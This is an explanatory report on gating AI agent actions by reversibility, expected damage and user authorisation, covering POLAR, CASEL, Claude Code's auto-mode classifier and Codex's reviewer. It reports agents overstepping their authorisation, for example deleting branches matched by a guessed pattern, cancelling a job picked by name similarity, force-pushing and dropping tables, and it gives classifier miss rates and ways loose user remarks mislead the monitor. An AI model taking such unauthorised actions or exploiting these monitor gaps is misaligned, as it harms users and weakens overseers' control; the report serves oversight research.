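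Waghmare and Sufi tried two safer methods on the files. One restored the saved copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. This protected later work but left the mistake for a person to fix. The other was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but stopped when both had changed the same line.

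An undo window can close long before a backup expires. If the office agent garbles the price list at nine and a colleague adds a new product at ten, restoring last night's copy will erase the colleague's work. That edit hasn't happened yet when the agent's call is classified. A tier that assumes a clean restoration therefore depends partly on a prediction of how soon someone will notice the mistake and who else uses the file.

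Tests on Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, found an exception to one of the registry's own R1 ratings. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) is to move the branch back by one commit. This worked for an ordinary commit. During a merge, it restored the files but lost the markers that show a merge is under way. If a colleague had committed something after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk.

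Reopening a closed browser tab restored a half-written message in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text written in a rich-text editor. The registry puts closing the browser in R3 and Sufi rated it R4. Either could be right, depending on the page.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, so the results do not show how often undo fails. The Git and SQLite tests cover six tools in 16 situations. They made edits one at a time and did not cover crashes or expired permissions. Nobody has compared results with and without the tiers in a live company. But a few counterexamples are enough to refute the argument that an action is safe because it has an undo command. They are also the best evidence for classifying each call by its recovery path, since in each test the same tool's action was recoverable in one state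 and not in another.

### POLAR and the weakest step

Waghmare and Sufi's software looks up a tier that someone has declared. For customer-service agents, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the undo steps before each call and scores them. A person first writes down how each tool's changes could be reversed, using five relations.

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
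| Exact inverse | Another tool undoes the change exactly. | *w* |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own change while a stated condition holds. | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool undoes the change at a cost. | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace. | 0 |
| External side effect | The tool reaches the outside world, for example by email. | 0 |

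The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is the writer's confidence in the entry. The loss, also between 0 and 1, represents what the compensation leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls so far, then works backwards to find an undo step for each change. It gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or no complete sequence exists.

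Suppose an airline's agent wants to change a passenger's baggage and cancel another booking in one sequence. The undo step for the baggage scores 0.95. Cancelling is only compensable, because a new booking gets a new reservation number and may cost more. The cancellation has a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The sequence scores min(0.95, 0.72) = 0.72, so POLAR refuses it. Averaging the scores instead would let an easy undo hide a difficult one.

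The score depends heavily on numbers that someone has picked by hand. If the writer had set the loss at 0.1, the cancellation would have scored 0.81 and passed. Among 979 approved sequences, the score took only four values (1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810), so it works much more like a set of tiers than a continuous scale. Taking the minimum also ignores how losses add up. Ten changes that each score 0.81 pass together, even if the passenger would have to pay ten fees to reverse them. Kang and colleagues do add up the losses, but only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed.

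The tests of POLAR on τ²-bench covered six models in three settings (an airline, a shop and a telecoms company), with 150 runs attempted for each combination. Average task reward, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. Of the two strongest, gpt-oss-120B lost 0.07 on airline tasks and 0.24 on shop tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B lost 0.12 and 0.21. Even these two are well behind today's leading models, so the losses are probably a better guide than the gains for a developer choosing a gate now.

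Even the gains may not come from the search for undo steps. The airline's entries contain no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, it blocked almost every change. Rewards still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. Each version had its own baseline and the margins of error overlap, but the result gives no reason to think POLAR does better than blocking almost every change. A weak agent that often makes wrong bookings may score higher when it can't make any.

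Task reward is also the wrong measure of safety, because an agent can lose reward whether POLAR blocks a harmful call or a routine one. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, or as authorised or unauthorised. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which it classed as external side effects. It blocked gpt-oss-120B's attempts to process a return 150 times. A customer who sends back a pair of shoes wants the return to be final, so it shouldn't be blocked just because it can't be reversed.

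## The case for ranking actions by expected damage

A rule based only on whether an action can be undone can block a harmless shoe return and allow a reversible change that costs thousands before anyone notices it. The third view treats reversibility as one factor among several. People should focus their attention on the actions with the largest expected loss, which is the chance that an action is wrong multiplied by the damage the mistake would do.

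*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two calls, a search and an irreversible transfer, that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. A system that ranks calls by the model's uncertainty treats them alike.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule for when an agent should ask. Suppose the agent is right with probability *p*, a mistake costs *W*, and asking a person costs *L*. Acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, so the agent should ask when

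(1 − *p*) × *W* > *L*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *L*/*W*.

If a check takes €2 of someone's time and a wrong refund loses €40, the office agent should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. For a €2,000 refund, it would have to be 99.9% sure. Reversibility matters because it lowers *W*, the loss from a wrong action. If the company can recover the money for €5 in fees, the agent only has to be 60% sure.

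### A formula from credit risk

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they would fail to recover, and the amount owed at default. With a 2% chance of default, 40% unrecovered and €100,000 owed, the expected loss is €800. Nagaraj and Lee replace each term with a counterpart for agents:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

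The probability of a harmful action depends on how long the agent works without a check. If each step independently has a chance *h* of being harmful, the agent gets through *T* steps safely with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

Severity is the counterpart of the unrecovered share of a debt:

severity = magnitude × (1 − *ψ*)

*ψ* = chance of detection in time × chance of repair once detected

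Blast radius includes permissions that the agent holds but rarely uses, because an attacker could exploit them.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps between checks, with *h* = 0.001 and $50,000 within reach. People detect 90% of harmful actions in time and can repair 80% of those. The magnitude is set to 1, meaning the company loses the whole $50,000 unless someone recovers it.

- Probability: 1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.181
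- Severity: 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28
- Expected harm: 0.181 × 0.28 × $50,000 ≈ $2,540

| Change to the example | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| No change | $2,540 |
| 400 steps between checks | $4,620 |
| *h* falls to 0.0001 | $280 |
| Repair always works once someone notices | $910 |
| Repair always works, but people notice only half of the mistakes in time | $4,530 |
| Nobody can repair anything | $9,070 |
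| Nobody can repair anything, but only $5,000 is within reach | $910 |

An irreversible action with $5,000 at stake thus has the same expected damage as one with $50,000 at stake that is 90% recoverable. A scheme based on reversibility alone would put the $5,000 action in the higher tier. The table also shows that a perfect backup does little to reduce expected damage if people often notice mistakes too late.

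Doubling the number of steps nearly doubles the expected harm. Nagaraj and Lee write that the probability rises more than proportionally, but their formula gives a slightly less than proportional rise.

The formula covers a whole session. For a single call, *T* is 1 and the expected harm in the example is only $14. Nagaraj and Lee use the factors to sort whole agents into tiers, so an agent that makes irreversible payments with little review ranks above one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

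### A simulated test on single calls

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to individual calls. Their software estimates the chance that a call is wrong and scores its consequence from 0 to 1, based on the tool's severity label and the size of the call, such as the number of records or the amount of money. In a simulation, they compared several ways of choosing which calls to check, each with the same computing budget. Reversible changes could go to a sandbox for a trial run, irreversible ones to a person for approval, and any call could get an automatic check.

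| Basis for choosing checks | Tasks with a serious error | Average harm per task | Calls sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Chance × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

Ranking actions by probability times consequence gave the lowest average harm, as it is designed to. But ranking by consequence alone left fewer tasks with a serious error, so a company that mainly wants to avoid disasters has some reason to ignore probability. CASEL starts from probability times consequence but also accounts for the resources each check uses, including people's time, and so needs about 30% fewer approvals for similar average harm.

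Small losses can also add up over a task, and POLAR's minimum score does not account for this. Zhang and colleagues tried capping the total expected harm from unchecked calls in each task. The cap raised the share of tasks with a serious error to 11.82%, because once a task reached it, the software used its checks on low-risk calls near the end.

The results depend on assumptions about how well the checks work, including that human approval removes 96% of errors. Most irreversible actions in the simulation have consequence values between 0.55 and 1, so it reveals little about how the ranking handles irreversible but trivial actions like sending the thank-you note. Zhang and colleagues credit most of CASEL's gain to matching the check to the action's reversibility, since serious errors rose to 15.53% of tasks when they allowed only automatic checks. But that restriction also removed the two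 strongest checks, which may explain some of the increase.

### Scoring stakes in real use

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls, drawn at random from the public API through which other companies' software uses its models. Claude read each call in context and scored it from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

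Building hidden ways to steal access keys averaged 6.0, and moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8. Showing patients' medical records to users scored 4.4, twice the 2.2 for autonomous cryptocurrency trading. A scheme based only on whether an action changes anything would put showing the records in its lowest tier and the trades well above it. The scores measure stakes but leave out the chance of a mistake, so they don't measure expected damage.

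Claude also judged 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would class as compensable, so the share depends partly on how "irreversible" is defined.

Anthropic treats the risk scores as comparisons, not precise measurements, because it set no fixed criteria for each level. It checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy limits kept its staff from reading the sampled calls. The staff could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place, and they think many of the riskiest calls were security tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and all came from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents that make many small calls, such as repeated file edits, carry more weight in the sample than agents that finish a job in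 a few calls.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, scored the stakes of tools by occupation, without looking at any calls. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and had a language model match each one to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In an O*NET survey, workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Each tool's score is the survey score of the occupation it supports, on a scale from 0 to 100, where below 50 is low stakes and above 75 is high.

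Most tools that let agents change something served medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more tools than expected for such a high-stakes field. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

An occupation's score is a poor guide to a single action, because a tool that renames a bank's spreadsheets can score as high as one that transfers the bank's money. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle their less consequential tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. The matching is also uncertain, since human validators agreed with the model on the broad area of work 78% of the time and its choice of specific tasks was less reliable. The study can show where high-stakes use may be growing, but a developer could not use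 it to set tiers.

### Rare disasters and averages

Irreversible actions could cause much of the harm even though they make up only 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's data. If each irreversible call caused an average loss of €1,000 and every other call €1, the 0.8% would account for 89% of the total. Anthropic warns that its averages can hide the riskiest uses. An average for a group of similar calls can also hide one disastrous deletion among hundreds of harmless ones.

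Ranking actions by expected damage can also give very different risks the same rank. A 10% chance of losing €1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing €100 million both have an expected loss of €100, but only the second could bankrupt a small company. *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) distinguishes such cases by describing risk as a list of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and consequence.

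Multiplying averages can get the expected loss wrong. Nagaraj and Lee point out that one attack can make harmful actions more likely, delay detection and extend the agent's reach at the same time. In their simulation, attacks affected 3% of sessions. Multiplying the average factors gave an expected loss of $838, less than half the true average of $1,775. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Calculating the loss for each scenario separately would correct the average, but the average would still be a poor guide to the worst sessions.

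Nagaraj and Lee therefore set limits on the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. In one example, just under 0.6% of sessions contain an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. Those sessions make up almost three-fifths of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least about $29,700, far above the company's limit of $2,500. Better detection and backups cannot lower that average, and the only remedy is to stop the agent from taking the action. The paper acknowledges that its proof assumes reviewers cannot catch the action before it happens. If a person approves each transfer and catches some of the bad ones, review can also prevent some of the losses.

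*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses five criteria to decide how far to automate an action, including the severity of a mistake and whether attackers can influence the inputs, but calls reversibility "the single most important" because it limits the loss from an error. That is a good reason to give reversibility extra weight when a loss could be ruinous, but a weaker one for putting it first everywhere, as the 13-hour interruption at AWS illustrates.

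Supporters of ranking by expected damage can accept a limit on the worst losses and still rank all other actions by their average damage. The limit would send a ruinous transfer to a person for review without also sending every thank-you note. But the limit requires estimates of the rarest events, for which companies have the least data.

### Working with guessed inputs

Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration, and they call estimating real ones the central unsolved problem. Harmful actions are rare, and attackers try to make past frequencies useless as a guide. Adding different kinds of damage into a single total also requires a common unit. They see no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars, and argue that setting an exchange rate only hides a value judgement.

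The best reply is that many decisions do not need precise estimates. A developer who puts the chance of error on the €40 refund between 10% and 30% already knows that the agent should ask.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the estimates are too low. Halving every estimated chance of error raised the share of tasks with a serious error to 16.6%, and halving every estimated consequence raised it to 18.8%. Ranking by the chance of error alone still did worse with the same amount of computing, at 23.4% and 25.9%. These results only modestly support ranking by expected damage, because halving every estimate keeps the calls in the same order. Underestimating only the most dangerous calls would be a harder test.

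Developers can also rank actions without putting numbers on them. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by whether someone can restore the earlier state, whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own files and accounts, and whether the action gives anyone lasting access. The highest grade is for a series of increasingly severe actions, such as leaking data and then deleting it. Scoring each call separately could miss such a series. But a developer cannot tell from grades alone whether a likely small loss deserves more attention than an unlikely large one.

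The chance of error is also hard to estimate when the instruction is vague. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by leaving the user's intent unclear in 10% of calls, so a call could run correctly and still not do what the user wanted. Letting the agent ask what the user meant cut the share of tasks with a serious error from 18.5% to 8.4% with the same amount of computing. The size of this gain means little because the simulation assumed that asking would resolve 95% of these errors and that automatic checks and sandboxes would resolve none. The assumption about checks is reasonable, though, since a trial run can show that a command will delete the old customer records but not whether the manager wanted them deleted.

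## The case for judging an action by what the user authorised

The fourth view judges an action mainly by what the user wanted. If a manager tells the office agent to permanently delete the March test database, the deletion is irreversible but exactly right. Suppose the manager instead asks the agent only to find a free hour in a colleague's calendar, and it also gives itself access to the payroll folder. Nobody asked for that access, even though a colleague can remove it in seconds.

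*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if it lies outside what the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as a folder of access keys. The definition does not mention reversibility or damage. Working out what a request authorises is the hard part, because users rarely list what is off limits.

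### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, applies this view in a working product. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic describes three levels of review:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without any judgement. So do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run, because the user can review them later through version control.
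- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

Auto mode therefore applies the consent test to only some of an agent's actions. An unwanted edit inside the project is overeager by Qu and colleagues' definition, but auto mode lets it run because the user can catch it afterwards.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes the results of tool calls because they could contain instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier first works out what an action would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses the script's contents. It then decides whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. It treats anything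 the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, in four groups:

- destroying or leaking data, for example by mass-deleting cloud storage or by force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a program's code;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions;
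- crossing trust boundaries, for example by running code from an outside source or searching for usable passwords;
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by changing a live system or a job the agent did not create.

The user's consent can lift some of these blocks but not others, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains.

| Kind of rule | What lifts the block | Example |
|---|---|---|
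| Hard denial | Nothing the user says to the agent | Sending code or secrets to an outside destination |
| Soft denial | A message that describes the exact action, or a standing exception | Force-pushing, or deleting branches on the server |
| Exception | Nothing needs lifting | Deleting a job that the agent itself created in the same session |

Consent has to be specific. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Users can also withdraw consent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user who types "don't push" blocks even pushes that the default rules allow. The block lasts until the user lifts it, and the agent cannot lift it by judging that a condition has been met.

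### "Clean up old branches" and "cancel my job"

In the branch incident from Anthropic's log, the user had not said which branches were old, so the agent built a search pattern to find them on the remote server. If the user had told the agent to delete two named branches from the server, the current rules would allow the same kind of command. A scheme based on reversibility would put both deletions in the same tier.

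In the other incident, a user typed "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list of jobs for the most similar name and tried to delete that job. The user had clearly asked for a cancellation, but the agent guessed which job to cancel, and it might have belonged to someone else. A colleague whose job is deleted can probably restart it and lose only the hours already spent, so the action might count as compensable on the recovery view whoever owned the job, while on the authorisation view its classification depends on who the owner was.

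This case also shows a drawback of hiding tool results from the classifier. If the user never typed a job number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the number in the list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback because hiding the results protects against planted instructions.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again, reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested the launch version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions.

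| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

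In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or deletion, but gave too much weight to something the user had said. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action later. The users had given consent, but not for the action's full blast radius. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

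Hiding the user's messages would stop them from misleading the classifier, but it would also remove the only evidence of what the user wants. Of the versions Anthropic tried, one that saw only the agent's commands had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later release extended the default to every plan. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

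Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change mainly by how badly people review permission prompts. Users approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Most of the launch version's misses also involved a loose remark that seemed to permit the action, and an experiment with clearly dangerous commands provides little evidence about that problem.

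A second comparison comes closer to measuring consent. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June and had a model rate how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users were not assigned to a mode at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the work they did in each mode.

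People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Its 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than an automated reviewer. This implies that people who approved each action blocked 5.6 points more than the reviewer. However, they had only 18 decisions to make, and practising on examples first may have made them more alert.

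The advance rules did little because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under those rules, participants had approved 133 when asked. Yan counts these as overreach because they fell outside the original request. A supporter of the authorisation view could object that a user who understands the question and clicks "yes" has consented.

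OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. It judges only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox, and it approves risky ones if the user explicitly asked for them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests inside the company and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The 9.7% it approved is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's figure came from real sessions.

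### Requests that do not state their limits

An independent test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, using requests that were deliberately vague about their limits. The three agents' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, and showed no statistically significant tendency to block those actions more often than authorised ones.

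The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating whose files or jobs the agent could touch, and showed the reviewers the same actions again.

| Agent | Overreach approved, original request | Overreach approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
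| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had read. A careful person with the same information could not have known the rule either, so the miss rates are high partly because users didn't state their rules. But a reviewer that treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised should have stopped when the request was vague, and Claude Code's reviewer often didn't.

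Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, no agent proposed an action outside the stated limits. When Qu and colleagues removed the statement of consent from otherwise identical requests, the share of Claude Code runs with an overeager action rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Clearer requests may therefore prevent more overreach than a better judge would. However, Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and a busy manager will not write such complete ones.

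A command can do more than the user authorised, even when the user asked for it by name. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that auto mode allowed. One deployed a project but also overwrote part of its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. A report on what each command did in a sandbox was enough to justify blocking it. Such a report cannot show what the user wanted, but without it the reviewer has no accurate account of the command's effects to compare with the request.

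### Whether anyone can audit such judgements

An examiner can check a bank's permitted tiers against its agent's credentials in advance, but nobody can check a verdict in advance if it depends on what a user will type next week. The verdict may not be stable either. Yang and colleagues put the same 24 overreaching actions to Claude Code's classifier three times under the original requests, and it approved 13, then 10, then 16. Anthropic also revises the rules often. Earlier releases blocked any direct push to a project's main branch, and current ones normally allow it.

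The record can also say little about why an action was blocked. In most sessions, Anthropic shows only the words "Blocked by classifier", because the model scores severity without writing an explanation. OpenAI's reviewer gives reasons, but Trębacz and colleagues concede that their approach "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and do not expect it to provide firm guarantees.

Supporters of the authorisation view can reply that a fixed label is predictable only because it leaves out the user's intention. A deletion tool has the same label whether the user named the branch to delete or the agent guessed it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, a benchmark by Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), each operation is permitted in half of its contexts and forbidden in the rest, so a reviewer that always gives an operation the same answer is wrong half the time.

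Companies can also limit how much depends on the model's judgement. A deny rule in Claude Code blocks an action before it reaches the classifier, whatever the user says. When a user overrides a refusal in OpenAI's Codex, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. Companies can also keep consent out of the tier, as Waghmare and Sufi do, so that an auditor can check the tier even though permission varies between sessions.

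Weighing consent together with risk can lead a reviewer to approve actions the user has ruled out. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high and the user has authorised it sufficiently. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with stated limits, the reviewer rated 76 overreaching actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. In explaining 15 of those approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. On the authorisation view, all 16 approvals were mistakes because the request had ruled the actions out, though someone who ranks actions by expected damage might defend some of them.

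## Whether reversibility is a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree

All four views use reversibility, but existing schemes differ on whether it is a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* uses a yes-or-no test, Waghmare and Sufi use the tiers R0 to R4, and Kang and colleagues use a score between 0 and 1.

### Restoring the starting state

The yes-or-no version comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. An action is reversible if some further sequence of actions brings back the state that existed before it. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, represent a state as the set of facts that are true in it. If action *a* turns state *s* into *a*[*s*], then a sequence of actions π reverses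 it when

π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

They concentrate on a stricter version, uniform reversibility, in which one fixed sequence of actions has to undo the change from every starting state under consideration. Renaming a file from "draft" to "final" meets this standard because the same command always restores the old name. Setting a price to €40 does not, because the old price may have been €35 or €45, and no fixed command can restore both. The company can still undo the change, but only if it has a record of the old price.

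Whether an action is reversible also depends on which starting states count. Deleting a file from Amazon S3 is reversible if the question covers only accounts with versioning switched on, but not if it covers all accounts. Faber and colleagues therefore make the set of states an explicit part of the definition, so an action can be classified only once that set is specified.

Even then, the answer can be hard to compute. Deciding whether a short, fixed undo sequence exists for every possible state is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) extends the question from single actions to types of action, such as loading any package onto any truck. No program can answer it in every case if the starting states can be described by any logical formula. But the paper also proves that if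 a fixed sequence undoes an action for one package and one truck, whatever else is true at the time, the same sequence works for all packages and trucks. Someone labelling such a tool in advance can therefore safely use one label for every call.

Attempts to undo an action can also fail, so *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of reversibility. An action is weakly reversible if its effects might be undone and strongly reversible if they can always be undone. In the paper's example, someone airs a room by opening a window and a door. Closing the window in the draught may break it beyond repair, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If closing the door first makes it safe to close the window, airing the room is strongly reversible.

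The guarantee assumes fairness, which means that anyone who repeats an action often enough will eventually see each of its possible outcomes. This is a reasonable assumption about an unreliable network connection but a poor one about people, since a stranger who received the wrong refund can refuse to return it however often the company asks. An action is therefore weakly reversible at best if undoing it depends on a stranger's goodwill.

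### Compensation and learned scores

Database researchers had already accepted something less than exact restoration. Each step of a saga has a compensating step, which *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) illustrates with airline seats. Suppose a flight has 80 bookings, an agent makes the 81st by mistake, and another passenger then makes the 82nd. Resetting the count to 80 would lose that passenger's booking, so the compensating step subtracts one instead, leaving 81. This undoes the mistake "from a semantic point of view", as the paper puts it, without restoring the earlier state.

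The airline wants the database in a state it was not in before the mistake, so the planning definition is a poor test of good recovery. Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite test also showed this.

Compensation can fail too. Garcia-Molina and Salem observe that if a bug stops a compensating step, the system can neither cancel the saga nor finish it. They suggest writing a second version of the step in advance or having a programmer repair it by hand, which they call inelegant but practical. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends steps that are safe to repeat, in case the compensation stops halfway. It also warns that the logic is specific to each application, so a company cannot write one general undo for all its tools.

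A company that counts compensation as a form of reversal has to decide how much compensation is enough. Zhai and colleagues count an action as irreversible if compensation is prohibitively expensive, so a cost threshold separates their last two tiers.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define an explicit degree of reversibility for agents that learn by trial and error:

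φ_K(*s*, *a*) = the highest achievable chance of returning to state *s* within *K* steps of taking action *a*

With no limit on the number of steps, an action is reversible if its score, the chance of recovery, is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. If each action has only one possible outcome, the score is always 0 or 1, so values in between come entirely from randomness in the outcomes. The score does not measure expense, so a guaranteed recovery that costs €10,000 scores 1 if it takes few enough steps.

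Calculating this chance exactly is usually too hard, so Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate it from the order of events. They train a neural network to predict which of two moments from a recording, shown in random order, came first. A whole vase always comes before the broken one, so the network gives that order a probability near 1. An open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, so the network gives either order a probability near 0.5. *Learning to Undo* (2025) explains that a probability near 1 points to an irreversible change, and one near 0.5 to a reversible one.

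The method can classify a change as irreversible just because the agent always acts in the same order. If the office agent always reads the calendar before renaming a file, the network may learn that the second state can't lead back to the first. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents that keep changing their behaviour and act partly at random. They prove that the probability of seeing the reverse order is at least half the probability that the agent, under its current behaviour, returns to the earlier state. So if the reverse order is very rare, that agent rarely returns.

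The corresponding guarantee for other ways of behaving is much weaker. If the agent takes every available action at least 10% of the time, the probability of seeing the reverse order for an action it could reverse in five steps might be as low as 0.1⁵ / 2, or five in a million. A company's logs would have the same weakness. If nobody has ever restored the database from its backup, deletion looks permanent in the logs even if the backup works.

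### Cost, time and other people's help

Suppose the office agent makes three mistakes in a week. It deletes a server that the cloud provider can restore for 30 days (a "soft delete"), transfers the company's internet domain to the wrong person, and cancels a hotel booking for a trade fair.

| Mistake | Cost of recovery | Time available | Whose help the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted server | A few minutes' work | 30 days | Nobody's, if its own administrator can restore the server |
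| Transferred domain | Staff time and perhaps legal fees | Uncertain, and recovery gets harder if the new holder sells the domain | The new holder's, or that of whoever can order the domain's return |
| Cancelled booking | Any rise in the room price | Until other guests take the last room | The hotel's |

Someone could call all three "reversible". They differ in three ways that vary independently, and each calls for a different kind of measurement.

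Cost is the easiest to express as a number. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds cost to the planning definition of reversibility and gives the example of a shopping agent. Every step costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" costs 1. Undoing an order means getting the item back into the cart, so the agent has to cancel the order, search again and add the item again, at a cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, which brings the cost to 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The item may also sell out while the agent is adding it, which forces another search. This could happen any number of times, so undoing a shipped order costs at least 12, with no upper limit.

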